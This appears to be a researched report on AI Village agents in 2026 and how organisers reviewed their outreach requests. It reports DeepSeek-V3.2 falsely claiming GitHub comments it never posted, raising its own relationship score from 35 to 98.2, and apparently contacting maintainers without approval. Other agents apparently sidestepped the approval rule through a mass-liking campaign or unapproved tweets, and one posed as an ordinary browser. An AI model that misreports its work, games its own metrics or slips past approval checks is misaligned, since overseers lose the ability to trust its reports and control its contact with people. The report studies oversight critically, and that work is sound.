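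If the organisers could spare only an hour a day to review 54 daily requests, they would have about 67 seconds for each. If they spent three minutes on each instead, they would answer 20 a day and leave 34, so 170 requests would be waiting by the end of a five-day week. An agent with a one-week goal might then get permission after the goal had ended. A daily cap on requests would limit the workload and make the agents choose their best ideas, but the organisers are not known to have set one.

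Approvals were slow during the fundraiser even with only four to six agents working on the campaign, which suggests that the number of agents isn't the only problem. The organisers may have been busy with other things.

Three minutes may also be too short to check what a message claims. In its profile of DeepSeek-V3.2, AI Digest reports that the organisers approved an email from that agent, which then withdrew it after noticing that it overstated a claim. The organisers had either missed the overstatement or not thought it serious enough to refuse the email. This is only one case, but exaggeration was the main fault of the autumn 2025 emails.

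### Four months of chasing numbers

On 6 July 2026 the organisers gave each agent its own quantity to maximise. According to Gemini 3.1 Pro's notes, the goals were meant to run for two to five weeks, but they lasted until 6 November. Several agents needed an audience or customers, so they had a lasting reason to get around the approval rule.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to maximise the daily users of Owlet, a number puzzle it had made. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports a peak of 32 users on the second day, then around 10 a day, mostly from the Village itself. Hacker News blocked the agent, and "most outreach needed approvals it didn't get", which could mean denials, unanswered requests or requests it never made. Strangers were spared its emails, but the agent spent months publishing a page for every puzzle and 956 numbered essays instead, and neither measurably increased the number of users.

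Claude Fable 5 did somewhat better by writing to people who had already written to it. It ran a merchandise shop with a free website of fables, and readers emailed it requests, which it usually fulfilled within hours. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* reports roughly 20 orders and $360 in profit, mostly from people it had corresponded with by name. The most successful shop of 2025 made $126 in a contest of only a few weeks, so Fable 5 was earning more slowly. Still, its sales show that an agent can build a small group of customers through replies, which need no approval.

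Claude Opus 4.5 had to gain newsletter subscribers on Substack. Its subscriber count stayed around 1,900 for months, then passed 2,000 with the help of what AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* calls a campaign of "thousands of likes", apparently on other people's posts. Substack normally notifies writers of likes, so the campaign may have sent unsolicited notifications to many strangers. It is unclear whether the organisers approved it. A like is easy to ignore and has no text to review, but a rule based on who receives a message and what it says doesn't handle thousands of likes well.

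#### The approvals and denials on record

The organisers have published no count of requests, approvals or denials. The posts listed in the AI Village newsletter archive up to July 2026 don't include one either. The most detailed record concerns DeepSeek-V3.2, whose goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village:

| Outreach by DeepSeek-V3.2 | Decision |
|---|---|
| Processing and p5.js, programming tools for artists | Denied |
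| Hydra and xyne-spaces | Denied |
| Gaming outreach | Denied |
| German-language outreach | Denied |
| Bug report to SwarmMemo, a platform that AI agents use | Approved; earned the agent 1,500 credits |
| Email that overstated a claim | Approved, then withdrawn by the agent |

AI Digest gives no reasons for the denials. These cases come from a summary by Claude Sonnet 5.5 that may have left others out, so they cannot be used to calculate an approval rate, but they fit the organisers' test. A bug report gives the people who run a platform information they can use. DeepSeek had also written accessibility guides for programming tools and games, and may have wanted to offer them to the projects the organisers did not let it contact. A maintainer would have had to read such a guide to find out whether it was any good.

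#### Contact outside the tool

In September DeepSeek began a GitHub campaign aimed at the human maintainers of open-source projects. According to AI Digest, the agent directed the campaign itself and reported that it had posted seven technical comments and received a reply from a maintainer. Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that nothing had been posted.

The Stochastic Parrot's *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026), an article on a site run by AI models, reports that on 17 September DeepSeek raised its own score for the quality of its relationships from 35 to 98.2 in under four hours. Its logs showed no outside reply in that time. It had credited itself with seven comments that two other accounts wrote before its own. One of its supposed posts had only printed the words "EXECUTING NOW". Its logs recorded links to three comments, but GitHub shows no page at any of them.

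Somebody may have removed those comments, or they may never have appeared publicly. There is no sign that a maintainer read any of them. DeepSeek later lowered its score to about 30. Neither account mentions an approval for the campaign, although in April Gemini 3.1 Pro had listed GitHub among the places where agents needed approval. If an agent doesn't ask, the organisers have no request to review. Another agent found the problem by checking GitHub.

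Other contacts fell outside the tool for more ordinary reasons. DeepSeek sent unsolicited emails offering mentorship, which mostly went unanswered. Several agents opted out, so the recipients were probably AIs and the emails exempt from approval. Claude Fable 5 accidentally emailed a stranger when it mistyped an @-tag, which notifies the user it names. It didn't know it was sending the email, so it had no reason to ask for approval. It later fixed the tag, checked the fix and apologised.

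The organisers also had to correct Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was trying to gain followers on delve.town. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reproduces the agent's memory of a message on 3 November in which Tekofsky asked it to refrain from tweeting and contacting humans for the time being, because the organisers had noticed that it was "writing repetitive messages on Twitter". An organiser who had reviewed each tweet should have seen the repetition, so either the organisers had approved tweeting in general or the agent had posted without asking.

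That instruction, which applied to one agent, is the only new restriction on outreach on record between July and early December. The organisers have announced no change to the tool's test or exemptions since Binksmith described them in June. There is also no published complaint from a recipient in those months comparable to Pike's. This is encouraging, given how many more agents there were, but the absence of published complaints is weak evidence.

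The goals since then have given the agents less reason to write to anyone. From 11 November they compiled a census of the world's AI agents, mostly by reading public pages. Claude Fable 5.1 admitted that it had posed as an ordinary web browser in an earlier search, then limited how many pages it requested from Moltbook and identified itself with a plain label. On 1 December the organisers asked the agents to maximise their own joy until the 11th. By the end of that week Claude Opus 4.5, which had emailed strangers the previous Christmas, had published more than 200 short pieces responding to the other agents' work.
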